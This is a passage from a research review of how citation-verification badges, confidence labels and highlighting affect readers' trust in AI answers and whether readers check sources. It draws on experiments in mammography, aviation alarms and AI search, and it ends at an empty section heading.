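Most badge systems label every claim, whereas older alarms interrupt only when something seems wrong. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this difference using a written message beside a mammogram instead of marks on the image. Across four experiments, 152 people without medical training searched for cancers that the researchers had pasted into healthy mammograms. Each person saw 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software's message was right two-thirds of the time for both kinds of image, so it flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

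Participants saw a message only when the software suspected cancer in two experiments, and a verdict on every image in the other two. The wording was either definite ("Cancer Present") or tentative ("Cancer Likely"), with matching negative messages in the experiments that labelled every image.

People missed more cancers when every image carried a verdict. The gap between misses on flagged and unflagged cancers, Patterson and Kunar's measure of over-reliance, was also larger. An explicit "Cancer Absent" apparently did more to discourage searching than the absence of a warning did. Participants' false alarms did not differ between the two designs.

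Definite messages increased the measured over-reliance, but they also produced the fewest misses overall when shown only on suspected cancers. Tentative wording therefore reduced the software's influence without making people better at the task. In one of the experiments with tentative wording, people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

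The base rate of 10 per cent matches the first worked example for citations. Only 18 per cent of the warnings were correct, an even lower share than for the strict verifier's red badges, while 95 per cent of the unflagged images were healthy. The participants were non-experts, as most users of a citation tool would be. But every group used the software, so the experiments show which design was better, not whether any of them was better than no aid.

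### Confidence that changes with the case

Aviation researchers have tested whether a warning works better when it comes with an indication of how much to trust it. An earlier study of icing, Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), showed the need for this. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the condition, and nine had a display that gave a command. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information left pilots worse off than those with no aid, especially when it came as a command.

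In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave two groups of 15 instructor pilots an icing aid that ran on a neural network. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw a continually updated indication of the aid's confidence in its own performance. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse a first response that did not work.

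The first group had the equivalent of the invented badge A described earlier, with the same number on every citation, and the second had something closer to badge B. The result is good evidence that case-by-case information can improve both trust and performance. It does not carry over completely to citation badges, because part of the benefit came from pilots changing their response after a mistake. A pilot can tell that the first response was wrong when the aircraft keeps losing lift, but a reader who trusts an unsupported sentence gets no such signal from the page.

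*Likelihood alarms* apply the same idea to warnings by using several levels instead of just on and off. Schuler describes an early test by Sorkin and colleagues in 1988, in which six students completed about 8,000 trials. They tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring numbers with the help of a two-level or four-level alarm. The four-level alarm was better only when the tracking was difficult. In a 2017 radar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, a likelihood alarm changed where people looked and how readily they reported a submarine, but it did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects. Green, yellow and red badges may therefore help a busy reader decide where to look without improving the judgement that follows.

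The kind of number also matters. In a combat-identification experiment, people who knew how often the aid's identifications were correct used it more appropriately. Bagheri and Jamieson told people what share of real faults an aid detected, and this brought no improvement. To work out from that figure how often an alarm is right, people also need the base rate and some algebra. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found that this is hard even for doctors. When they asked 48 physicians how likely a disease was after a positive test, the physicians got 10 per cent of the problems right with probabilities and 46 per cent with counts of cases. On this evidence, "about 3 in 100 green citations are unsupported" should be more useful to a reader than "our verifier catches 80 per cent of errors".

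### When the operator can check the alarm

A reader who sees a red badge can open the source, and in some experiments operators could likewise compare an alarm with the underlying data. Schuler describes in detail four such experiments, which Manzey and colleagues ran in 2014 with a simulated chemical plant. The share of correct alarms ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. When few alarms were genuine and people could not check them, many people ignored alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. People ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them, even when checking took more effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when their other task became more demanding.

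Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. As alarms became more accurate, people checked them less and more often followed them without checking, and the same was true of silences. Unchecked acceptance became more common than checking once about 70 per cent of alarms, or about 60 per cent of silences, were correct. These figures are rough, because only three studies provided data on checking alarms and only two on checking silences. In nearly all realistic cases, green badges are correct well over 60 per cent of the time, while the strict verifier's red badges are often correct less than 70 per cent of the time. This suggests that people who behaved like these operators would open the sources behind red badges but accept most green ones without doing so, leaving errors under green badges largely unexamined.

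### Predictions for citation badges

Taken together, these experiments support several predictions, some more firmly than others:

1. Readers will accept more of the unsupported claims that wrongly carry a green badge than they would accept of the same claims with no badge. Average accuracy could still rise, because the badges will also expose other errors.
2. When many red badges are false alarms, readers will mostly check them if the source is easy to open and time allows. Under pressure they will start to ignore them.
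3. A badge on every claim will produce more false reassurance than a warning on doubtful claims alone. Warnings alone will not remove the problem, since the mammography readers treated missing marks as reassurance too.
4. Graded badges will help more than a single figure for the whole system, mainly by helping busy readers decide which claims to check first.
5. Readers who have used a reliable verifier for some time will be slow to notice that it has become worse, or that a new subject is harder for it.
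6. Subject experts will be less affected by wrong badges, but many will still be affected.

The first and fifth predictions rely heavily on the mammography study. The first depends on a comparison of unmatched groups, and the fifth on a questionnaire that only half the readers returned. The third prediction has better experimental support, although that support comes from students looking at altered images.

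The comparison with alarms is weak in several places. Unlike a pilot, who cannot pause the aircraft, a reader can usually take another minute. Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency when people had no other task, so a professional fact-checker who works through citations one at a time might show little of it. A writer using the same tool while finishing a draft is much more like the participants who had other tasks to do.

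Feedback is a larger difference. In Schuler's experiments, people learned after each trial whether they had been right and adjusted how much they depended on the aid. Someone who uses an unsupported quotation may find out months later or never, so they are unlikely to develop the sensitivity to misses that Gérard and Manzey found. A reader who never opens a green source also cannot learn how often green is wrong. In one warehouse simulation that Schuler cites, misleading statements about an aid's reliability did not change how much people depended on it over two or four days of use. Without such experience, a badge's appearance and its maker's claims about it could matter more. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI confidence labels bear on this more directly.

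People also agree less about what counts as an error. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that earlier research on over-reliance mostly concerned tasks with established standards for a right answer, whereas a language model's output can be partly correct. A biopsy can settle whether a mammogram showed cancer, but no comparable test settles the disagreements about support described earlier.

Finally, being able to open the source should make readers less likely to ignore red badges, as checking did in the chemical-plant experiments. But a radiologist sees the film whether or not the software marks it, while a reader who trusts a green badge may never open the source. For readers who would otherwise have opened it, the mammography results may therefore understate how many errors a green badge would cause them to miss.

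## Do citations and confidence labels raise trust that is not deserved?

A reader who never opens a source still sees whether an answer has citations, and perhaps a "high confidence" label. Several experiments have measured how much these features change trust. Most used questionnaires and did not measure reliance. Only one used labels worded like a verifier's badge.

### Good citations and bad ones

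*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on citations. In spring 2024, Li and Aral recruited 4,927 people to represent US adults and showed each of them nine questions with answers from Google's AI Overviews. Five questions were policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and the others covered inflation, jobs lost to AI, vaccines and climate change. Six groups saw the same text presented in different ways. One group saw plain AI answers, and another saw the answers formatted as ordinary search results. The other four saw AI answers with either reference links, coloured highlighting, feedback from other users or a note on how the system worked. People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

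Reference links raised the trust score by 0.09 points. Everyone in that group saw some answers with sound links and some in which the researchers had replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. The bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant (the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.05 to a very slight rise). This does not quite show that invented references raise trust as much as real ones, because the altered answers kept their other links.

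One of the nine answers, on how governments fight inflation, is more telling. It included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for *deflation*, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Google's system had made this mistake itself. Inflation was one of only three questions for which links raised trust significantly. The links therefore increased trust in a partly wrong answer, though a single answer can't establish a pattern.

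People shown answers with links spent about six seconds longer on each page than people shown plain answers, and made a third of a click more on average. The count covered every click on the page, including those on the rating scales, and typically came to more than eight, so the increase does not mean that one reader in three opened a source. The extra reading time was mostly on the first three questions. Even on the first question, when people were looking hardest, those who got a bad link rated the answer no lower than those who did not.

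Li and Aral also report that people with more trust in an answer clicked more and spent less time on it, perhaps because they read it less critically. The relationship with time was very weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less on a page where people spent roughly fifty seconds, and trust explained about 0.1 per cent of the variation in time.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with 303 participants. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, with no citations, one or five, shown as bracketed numbers. For some participants, the citations linked to the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others saw only bad citations, which were links left over from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in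 each answer from 1 to 10.

Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations raised it by about 0.12 points, 0.27 less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The gain from relevant citations was about 4 per cent of the scale, compared with 1.5 per cent for the links in Li and Aral's experiment.

The penalty for random citations is hard to explain. The bracketed numbers looked the same in both groups until someone hovered over one to see its web address, which people did for fewer than 10 per cent of the answers with citations. So few checks can hardly explain the whole penalty. Chance differences between the groups, or between the questions they asked, may have contributed. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they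 are.

When people checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, about the same as answers with no citation (7.73). Checking seems to have removed the undeserved gain in trust, although this comparison involves fewer than 200 answers. People's ratings of the next few answers did not fall, so checking did not make them warier. People who checked an answer also tended to trust it less, but the study cannot show whether checking reduced their trust or distrust led them to check.

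*Trust Me on This* (2026) measured how different explanations changed people's trust in answers written from retrieved passages. Participants did not always trust better answers more, and some ignored the explanations when they felt sure of the topic.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

A confidence label is harder to interpret than a citation. Warren and colleagues showed their eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. Some thought a percentage gave the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it gave the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview.

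How a reader should treat an answer labeled "85%" depends on what the number means. If it is the chance that the answer is right, the answer is usually safe to use as it stands. If it is the share of the answer that is accurate, something in the answer is wrong and the reader should look for it. If it measures agreement with the source, the reader still has to judge the source. A reader who thinks the system has already checked the answer has no reason to do anything.

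In the survey of 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly, 79 per cent said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 59 per cent said the same for everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways they verified answers, well below searching online and looking at its sources.

The experiment had 5,151 participants, each of whom saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, gave an acceleration of 8 instead of 2, or started the drug at 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The screenshot also had one of the following:

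- a "high" or "low" confidence label;
- the same information in a more prominent bubble;
- a percentage, either 85 or 30;
- icons for sources;
- source icons together with confident or doubtful wording;
- no indicator.

Warren and colleagues paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers, so the confidence shown carried no information about whether an answer was right. People still rated high-confidence answers as more accurate, at 3.77 on a five-point scale compared with 3.62 for low-confidence answers. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62 respectively, so stated confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both differences are small, at about a sixth of the typical spread in ratings. They are similar partly because people were poor at recognising errors, such as a starting dose five times too high.

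The two effects did not interact, so high confidence raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as ratings of right ones. On these figures, a label's value depends almost entirely on its accuracy. If every right answer had a high-confidence label and every wrong answer a low-confidence one, the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers would roughly double, from 0.15 to 0.3 points. If the labels were reversed, the gap would disappear.

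The type of indicator mattered less. Simple labels and source icons received slightly more trust than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. Ratings with an indicator often did not differ from ratings without one.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again, and the differences between types of indicator disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The drop was largest when the wrong answer had a high-confidence label. Some of that extra drop may be the loss of trust that the label had added earlier, because the analysis compares changes in trust rather than its final level.

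Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to err towards low confidence, since people punish confident errors heavily. This might protect a product's reputation but would also cause more false alarms, which busy people may learn to ignore. Readers of cited answers seldom get such prompt feedback, so their first impression will often last.

In some respects, the experiment probably understates what labels can do. People looked at a static picture, had no decision to make and saw only one example, so they had little reason to study the label and no chance to learn how reliable it was.

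### Doubt expressed in words

A chatbot can also express doubt within its answer. Do and Geyer (2025) report in *Hide or Highlight* that, in a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance and improved people's judgements about the correct answer. This is stronger evidence of a benefit than a change in trust ratings. The effect varied with phrasing, so another hedge with the same meaning might not work as well.

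A long answer may also seem more reliable than it is, even before the reader looks at a badge. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. People often overestimated the models' accuracy, especially when the explanations were longer. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to match the model's confidence, people's confidence became better calibrated and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

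Both studies concern expressions of uncertainty in a model's own answers. A verifier could report its findings in similar words, such as "I couldn't find this in the city report", but neither study tested that.

### Does highlighting raise trust or lower it?

Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting lowered trust, while researchers at IBM found that it raised trust. The experiments differed in so many ways that the results may not conflict.

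Li and Aral describe their highlighting as a display of the model's certainty, but the explanation their participants read gave green and orange the same meanings as in Gemini's double-check button, which reported whether a Google search had found similar content. The experiment therefore in effect tested a verifier's badge, although on answers with the citations removed. Of these studies, it is the closest to the badges this report covers.

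Highlighted answers scored an average of 0.16 points lower for trust than plain ones. Li and Aral's estimates suggest that only orange alone had much effect, although they write that trust also fell when people saw orange and green together. Answers with orange alone scored 0.34 points below answers with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the average drop of 0.16 means that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two colours together barely changed it.

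Some loss of trust was reasonable, because the researchers put orange on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. It is more worrying that people spent five seconds less on each highlighted page than on a plain one, and even less time when orange was the only colour. A warning meant to prompt checking should make people spend longer on the page, although these people had no links to check.

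In the IBM study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), 104 IBM employees saw a single answer about Beyoncé's films. About half of it was wrong. For example, it called the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary. The answer appeared beside a Wikipedia passage that participants were to treat as accurate.

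Participants rated the plain version first, followed by six versions with factuality scores. Some versions coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, some coloured only the doubtful parts, and some added numbers. The researchers had written the scores by hand, so the study tested badges that are always right. Average trust rose from 2.63 on a seven-point scale to between 3.21 and 3.62, depending on the design. A later paper, *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments with 208 people in total, the second of which used different scenarios. People again preferred the version that coloured every phrase.

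| | Li and Aral | Do, Dugan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | The answer | The AI system that wrote it |
| What they saw without highlighting | An answer with no source | A half-wrong answer beside its source |
| Who made the comparison | Different people saw plain and highlighted answers | The same people saw both, with the plain version always first |
| What the colours meant | Whether a web search found similar content | How well the text matched the passage beside it |
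| Change in trust (seven-point scale) | −0.16 | +0.58 to +0.99 |

The most important difference between the studies is probably what people rated, because an accurate warning can make someone trust an answer less and the system that gave the warning more. Most of the IBM participants had also already noticed that the answer was poor, so the colours confirmed their opinion and showed that the system could detect its own errors. But for many of Li and Aral's participants, the orange text was probably the first sign of a problem.

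The choice of which parts to colour seems to matter less than these differences. Colouring only the doubtful parts lowered trust in Li and Aral's experiment but raised it in IBM's. IBM always showed the plain version first, which may have exaggerated the gain in trust, because participants could easily guess that the later versions were meant to be improvements.

The effect of highlighting also varied by topic. In Li and Aral's data, it significantly lowered trust on inflation, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change, but not on gun control, policing, immigration or jobs lost to AI. This difference is hard to explain by people ignoring badges on subjects where they hold firm opinions, because taxes and climate change are about as divisive as gun control.

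The same IBM study includes a clearer example of trust rising for a poor reason. In another version, numbers in the answer pointed to sentences in the Wikipedia passage, much as citations do. Trust rose to 3.40, but people's rating of how easy the answer was to check fell from 4.29 to 3.81. Some found the numbering overwhelming and distracting.

A developer can also remove doubtful text or make it vaguer instead of highlighting it. Do and Geyer tested both methods with 148 people, who used AI-written biographies to answer questions. In one version, the software deleted details that human annotators had judged inaccurate. In another, it made them vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted both versions more than versions that highlighted either the doubtful or the reliable parts, and they did not think the answers were any worse.

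In that experiment the extra trust was largely deserved, because the errors were gone. A real verifier would miss some errors and delete some accurate details. Readers would then see no sign of which parts to check, and might trust the remaining errors more than if the doubtful text had stayed with a warning.

### Why average trust cannot show calibration

Suppose readers see 100 citations, 80 supported and 20 unsupported, and two different badges each raise the number they accept from 70 to 75.

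| | Supported citations accepted | Unsupported citations accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |
| Badge D | 72 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 75 |
| Badge E | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 |

A study that reported only the total would rate the two badges equally, even though badge D has nearly eliminated over-reliance and badge E has made readers more accepting of everything. Readers with badge E make slightly more correct decisions than readers with no badge (65 compared with 62), because most of the citations are good. The same problem arises when trust falls, because a drop of five points could mean that readers caught five more errors or rejected five more good citations.

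Experiments on highlighting have found mixed effects. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a model highlighted the facts from a question that it used in its reasoning. The highlights helped people short of time recognise right answers, but also tended to convince people that wrong answers were right. Warren and colleagues cite a study by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) that found the opposite pattern. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers. Average trust would rise in the first case and fall in the second, but measuring only the average would not show that highlighting had both helped and harmed people in each.

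Splitting participants into groups can help, but it needs care. In the Beyoncé study, 17 of the 104 participants rated the plain answer fairly accurate despite its errors. Their trust in the system fell when they saw the factuality scores, while trust rose among the other 87. Do and colleagues take this as evidence that people adjusted their trust to suit the system. It may be, but people who give unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones the next time, even if nothing has changed. The study also used only one answer, so it could not test whether the same people trusted good answers more than bad ones.

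Warren and colleagues' design is more informative because it tests both right and wrong answers with high and low confidence labels. The labels changed people's opinions of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, which the average would have hidden. The study still doesn't show what people would have done next. Someone who rates a wrong dose 3.8 instead of 3.6 might be just as likely to look it up.

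## Do badges make people check the sources?

Whether a badge can get people to open more sources depends partly on how many they already open. Estimates of how often people open sources range from one search in a hundred to about half of all questions, because the studies put people in very different situations.

### How often people check without a badge

The lowest figure comes from everyday searching. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on browsing records that 900 US adults agreed to share. A fuller analysis, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on 1 per cent of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of those visits, and on 15 per cent of visits to pages without an overview.

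These records can't show that the overview caused the drop. An experiment by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, which Lazuk (2026) discusses in *Examining New Research*, did find that AI in search reduces visits to publishers' sites. But someone who only wants to know when a film came out has little reason to open a source, so the 1 per cent is a poor guide to what a writer would do before publishing a claim.

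In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 participants to find the right answers to eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong unaided. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI system called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. Half had links to three real and relevant web pages, and half had a paragraph of explanation.

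Participants opened a source in 22 to 28 per cent of the tasks that offered any, depending on the type of answer. Even so, sources reduced over-reliance. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 78 per cent of people agreed with it if it had no sources, compared with 68 per cent if it had some. Agreement with right answers, if anything, rose from 67 to 73 per cent.

The clicks account for only part of this improvement. The table covers all the wrong answers, with and without explanations.

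| When Theta was wrong | Number of tasks | Participants who still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 616 | 19.5% |
| Sources offered, none opened | 462 | 24.2% |
| Sources offered, at least one opened | 154 | 37.0% |

Offering sources raised accuracy on these questions by about 8 points. A little over half of that gain came from tasks in which the participant opened a source, and the rest came from tasks without a click. The gain without clicks could be chance, or seeing links may have made people think harder, as Kim and colleagues suggest. If more careful people clicked more, the gap between the last two rows overstates the effect of clicking.

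When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave Theta's answer 63 per cent of the time, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. Opening a source is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the answer successfully. Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers by about half a point out of seven, even when Theta was wrong and most people had followed it.

Participants were no more likely to open sources when an answer was wrong. Without an explanation, they opened sources for 28.2 per cent of right answers and 27.9 per cent of wrong ones. With an explanation, the figures were 25.0 and 22.1 per cent.

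Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also found that whether a chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people looked elsewhere, in an experiment with much more checking. Their 199 participants answered six hard multiple-choice questions beside a chatbot that got about half of them wrong. They earned ten pence for each correct answer and could consult any source, with a button that opened a Google search for the question. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. People who trusted chatbots in general looked elsewhere less. People were more likely to visit ordinary web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

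Most people checked either every time or never. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages on every question, 63 on none, and 54 on some. Far more people never checked in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where 189 never opened a source, 45 did so every time they could, and 74 did so sometimes. In both experiments, only about a quarter of people varied their checking from one answer to the next.

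The chatbot's own links made up only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages that participants visited in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, so counting clicks on citations would have missed nearly all the checking. Visiting ordinary web pages did not make people significantly more accurate, but the test was unusually hard because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer.

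In both experiments, people checked right answers about as often as wrong ones. A badge that distinguished well between the two could therefore help them even if they opened no more sources than before.

### Why people skip the check

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academics use AI tools for half an hour on tasks from their own research. Nine said they did not trust these tools, and many called checking essential. They still skipped much of the checking, usually because the effort seemed greater than the benefit.

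Six of the academics put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that this may never happen. Six noticed inaccuracies and left them uncorrected. One saw that the tool had written "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4v" and decided "it kind of doesn't matter because it amounts to the same thing". The same person did check where a dataset came from, because the purpose of the task was to understand the dataset.

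Checking could also take a lot of work. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and had to try again without the last word. Searching failed for others because the tool had reworded the passage or they could not remember its exact wording.

One successful check could discourage further checks. A participant who had previously received inaccurate quotations confirmed one quotation and then did not check the next two. A green badge might have a similar effect, because it suggests that somebody has already checked. Badges that readers have to request may have no effect, since neither of the two participants who used Gemini clicked its double-check button. These observations come from a few people thinking aloud in front of an observer, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that they would have missed most quick decisions not to check.

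Larger surveys suggest that people often don't check AI output. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite one in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. In their own survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, some said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but reported 70 to 80 per cent trust when the information had to be correct.

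### Green, yellow and red underlines

Xu and colleagues' experiment with Story Assistant is the closest test of whether a badge affects how people check sources. Twenty-six creative professionals, most with more than eight years' experience, developed climate stories for 20 minutes with each of two versions of the tool, one plain and one with coloured underlines. Both versions gave quotations with numbered citations. Hovering over a number showed details such as the source's publisher and year, and clicking it opened the document.

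| Average per person | Plain version | Coloured underlines | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over citations or underlines | 3.46 | 21.35 | Yes |
| Source documents opened | 1.77 | 2.58 | No |
| Ease of checking (out of 7) | 5.19 | 5.38 | No |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | Yes |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the underlines increased "verification engagement", and they see a paradox in that people checked more but didn't find checking any easier. The sixfold rise in hovers is weak evidence that people checked more. In the coloured version, 525 of the 555 hovers were over the underlines. The plain version had no underlines, and its quotations did not respond to the mouse, so it had no equivalent hovers to count. An underlined quotation is also much bigger than a small number, and a pointer can easily cross it while someone is reading.

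In both versions, people could hover over a citation number to see who had published the source and when, but the number of hovers fell from about 90 to 30. People may have clicked the quotations instead, or the colour may have been enough for them, in which case the badge would have replaced a small check.

Opening a document is better evidence of checking, but the rise from 1.77 to 2.58 could easily be due to chance. The assistant wrote 1,340 quotations in all. If half were in each version, people opened about one document for every 15 quotations in the plain version and one for every 10 in the coloured version.

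Brief visits to documents (under 30 seconds) did increase significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. However, brief and long visits in the plain version add up to only 0.97 per person, while people opened an average of 1.77 documents. The software may have failed to record how long many visits lasted. If most of those visits were brief, the increase nearly disappears.

The most encouraging result is that people hovered over each low-confidence quotation 3.24 times on average and over each high-confidence one only 0.86 times. The colours seem to have drawn attention to the doubtful quotations, and unaided participants in the other two experiments did not direct their checks nearly as well. But the averages cover only the 18 people who hovered over both kinds, and leaving out anyone who ignored the doubtful quotations probably exaggerates the difference. Most hovers still landed on high-confidence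 quotations, because 94 per cent of the quotations were marked green. Xu and colleagues do not report which quotations' sources people opened, so it is unclear whether the extra attention led people to check the sources of the doubtful ones.

The coloured version also let people click a quotation to go to its exact place in the document, which the plain version did not. It had a three-dimensional map of the sources too, but only six people used it. If people did open more documents, the clickable quotations could be the reason. A third version with clickable quotations and no colours would have separated the two effects.

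The half-point rise in trust is also hard to interpret. Both versions produced answers in the same way, so the quotations were presumably no better. But people could now see which ones were doubtful, so some extra trust in the system might have been deserved. The statistical evidence for the rise is also weak, because Xu and colleagues compared 16 measures and the difference in trust only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

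Whether the trust was deserved depends largely on how many of the 1,256 green quotations were accurate, and nobody audited them. Xu and colleagues reviewed the 84 yellow and red quotations and found 79 of them wrong, so the warnings were nearly always correct. If 2 per cent of the green quotations were wrong, readers had false reassurance about 25 of them. At 7 per cent, the number would be 88, more than the 79 errors that the yellow and red underlines caught. Because the verifier compared only wording, few of these errors would be invented quotations, but many could be quotations that misrepresented their source.

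Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether participants noticed errors. Their experiment therefore gives some evidence that colours attract attention, but none that people used fewer bad quotations.

### Reminders and hedges

An interface can also ask people to check. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of chatbot answers about travel or services and about sleep. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw two additions below each answer: a row of generic labels such as "authoritative source A", and a note that the answer might be incomplete, with advice to check authoritative sources.

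People who saw the additions reported a stronger intention to check (4.72 out of 7, compared with 4.41). They rated the answers as slightly less trustworthy but were about as willing to rely on them. The difference in intention is weak evidence about behaviour, because people answered the questionnaire just after reading the advice to check in the note.

Yu and colleagues measured one action, opening a panel of source information below the questions. With the additions, 42 per cent of people opened it, compared with 27 per cent without. But by chance, the group with the additions had more college-educated people (30 per cent compared with 14). After adjustment for education and other characteristics, the odds of opening the panel were 1.76 times as high with the additions, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (margin of error 0.95 to 3.27). Yu and colleagues treat opening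 the panel as a sign of curiosity, not as proof that people checked the sources.

None of the answers in the trial was wrong, so extra caution could not have helped anyone catch an error. The same note appeared under every answer, so, like the shields beside every claim in LeapSpace, it did not help people choose which answers to check.

A hedge inside the answer may have a stronger effect. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, report a pilot in which people opened the source for 30 per cent of ordinary answers and 70 per cent of answers that began with "I'm not sure". Only six people took part, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that people who did not open the source accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant citation but only about 62 per cent of those with a relevant one, and it is unclear how they could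 have told the two apart.

### What a green badge does to the decision

The academics' reasons for skipping checks fit a simple rule. A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the claim is bad, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* is the loss from using a bad claim, and *c* is the cost of the check.

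Suppose that opening a source takes the scriptwriter one minute and exposes a bad citation 80 per cent of the time. A bad citation that the scriptwriter misses takes 20 minutes to correct later. The table shows the results of applying the rule to the example verifier from the section on accuracy.

| Citation | Chance it is unsupported | Average minutes a check saves | Worth one minute? |
|---|---|---|---|
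| No badge, careful assistant | 10% | 1.6 | Yes |
| Green badge, careful assistant | 2.3% | 0.4 | No |
| Red badge, careful assistant | 64% | 10.2 | Yes |
| Green badge, careless assistant (30% unsupported) | 8.3% | 1.3 | Yes |

The scriptwriter is right to skip the green citations from the careful assistant, and it would be unfair to call this complacency. Skipping them is a mistake with the careless assistant, but its green line looks exactly the same. The stakes matter even more than which assistant is used. If a lawyer would lose 40 hours of work to a bad citation, checking a green citation from the careful assistant would save 44 minutes on average, so the lawyer should open every source.

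Readers act on what they believe *p* to be, though, and few products state it. Someone who takes green as proof treats *p* as zero, so no loss is large enough to justify a check. Green can also lower *d*, because the errors a verifier misses tend to be ones a reader would also miss in a quick look at the source. Kim and colleagues' participants did much worse than 80 per cent even without that difficulty.

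A designer can instead reduce *c* by taking people straight to the quoted passage, as Xu and colleagues did. This makes checking more worthwhile for every claim, whatever the colour of its badge.

Yazan and colleagues found that most people either always check or never do. This seems at odds with the idea that people weigh up each claim, but every question in the experiment was worth the same ten pence and had the same search button, so people had little reason to treat the questions differently. The questions did differ in how hard they seemed for the chatbot, and people adjusted their checking accordingly. Perhaps people decide whether checking is worthwhile for a whole type of task and then stop thinking about it.

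If so, the same badge could warn people who never check sources about some errors, but harm those who always check if they stop when they see green. Even sceptical users can trust a wrong label. One of the academics distrusted the chatbot version of Consensus, a search tool for research papers, yet discarded a paper because a label in Consensus wrongly marked it as a systematic review.

Xu and colleagues' figures are weak evidence that the underlines prompted some people to check who would not otherwise have done so. The number who opened no documents fell from 15 of 26 in the plain version to nine in the coloured one. Those who did open documents opened about four each in both versions, so there is no sign that green underlines made habitual checkers stop. But these numbers are small, and 20 minutes with a new tool may be too short for people to lose a habit.

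## What happens when the badge is wrong?

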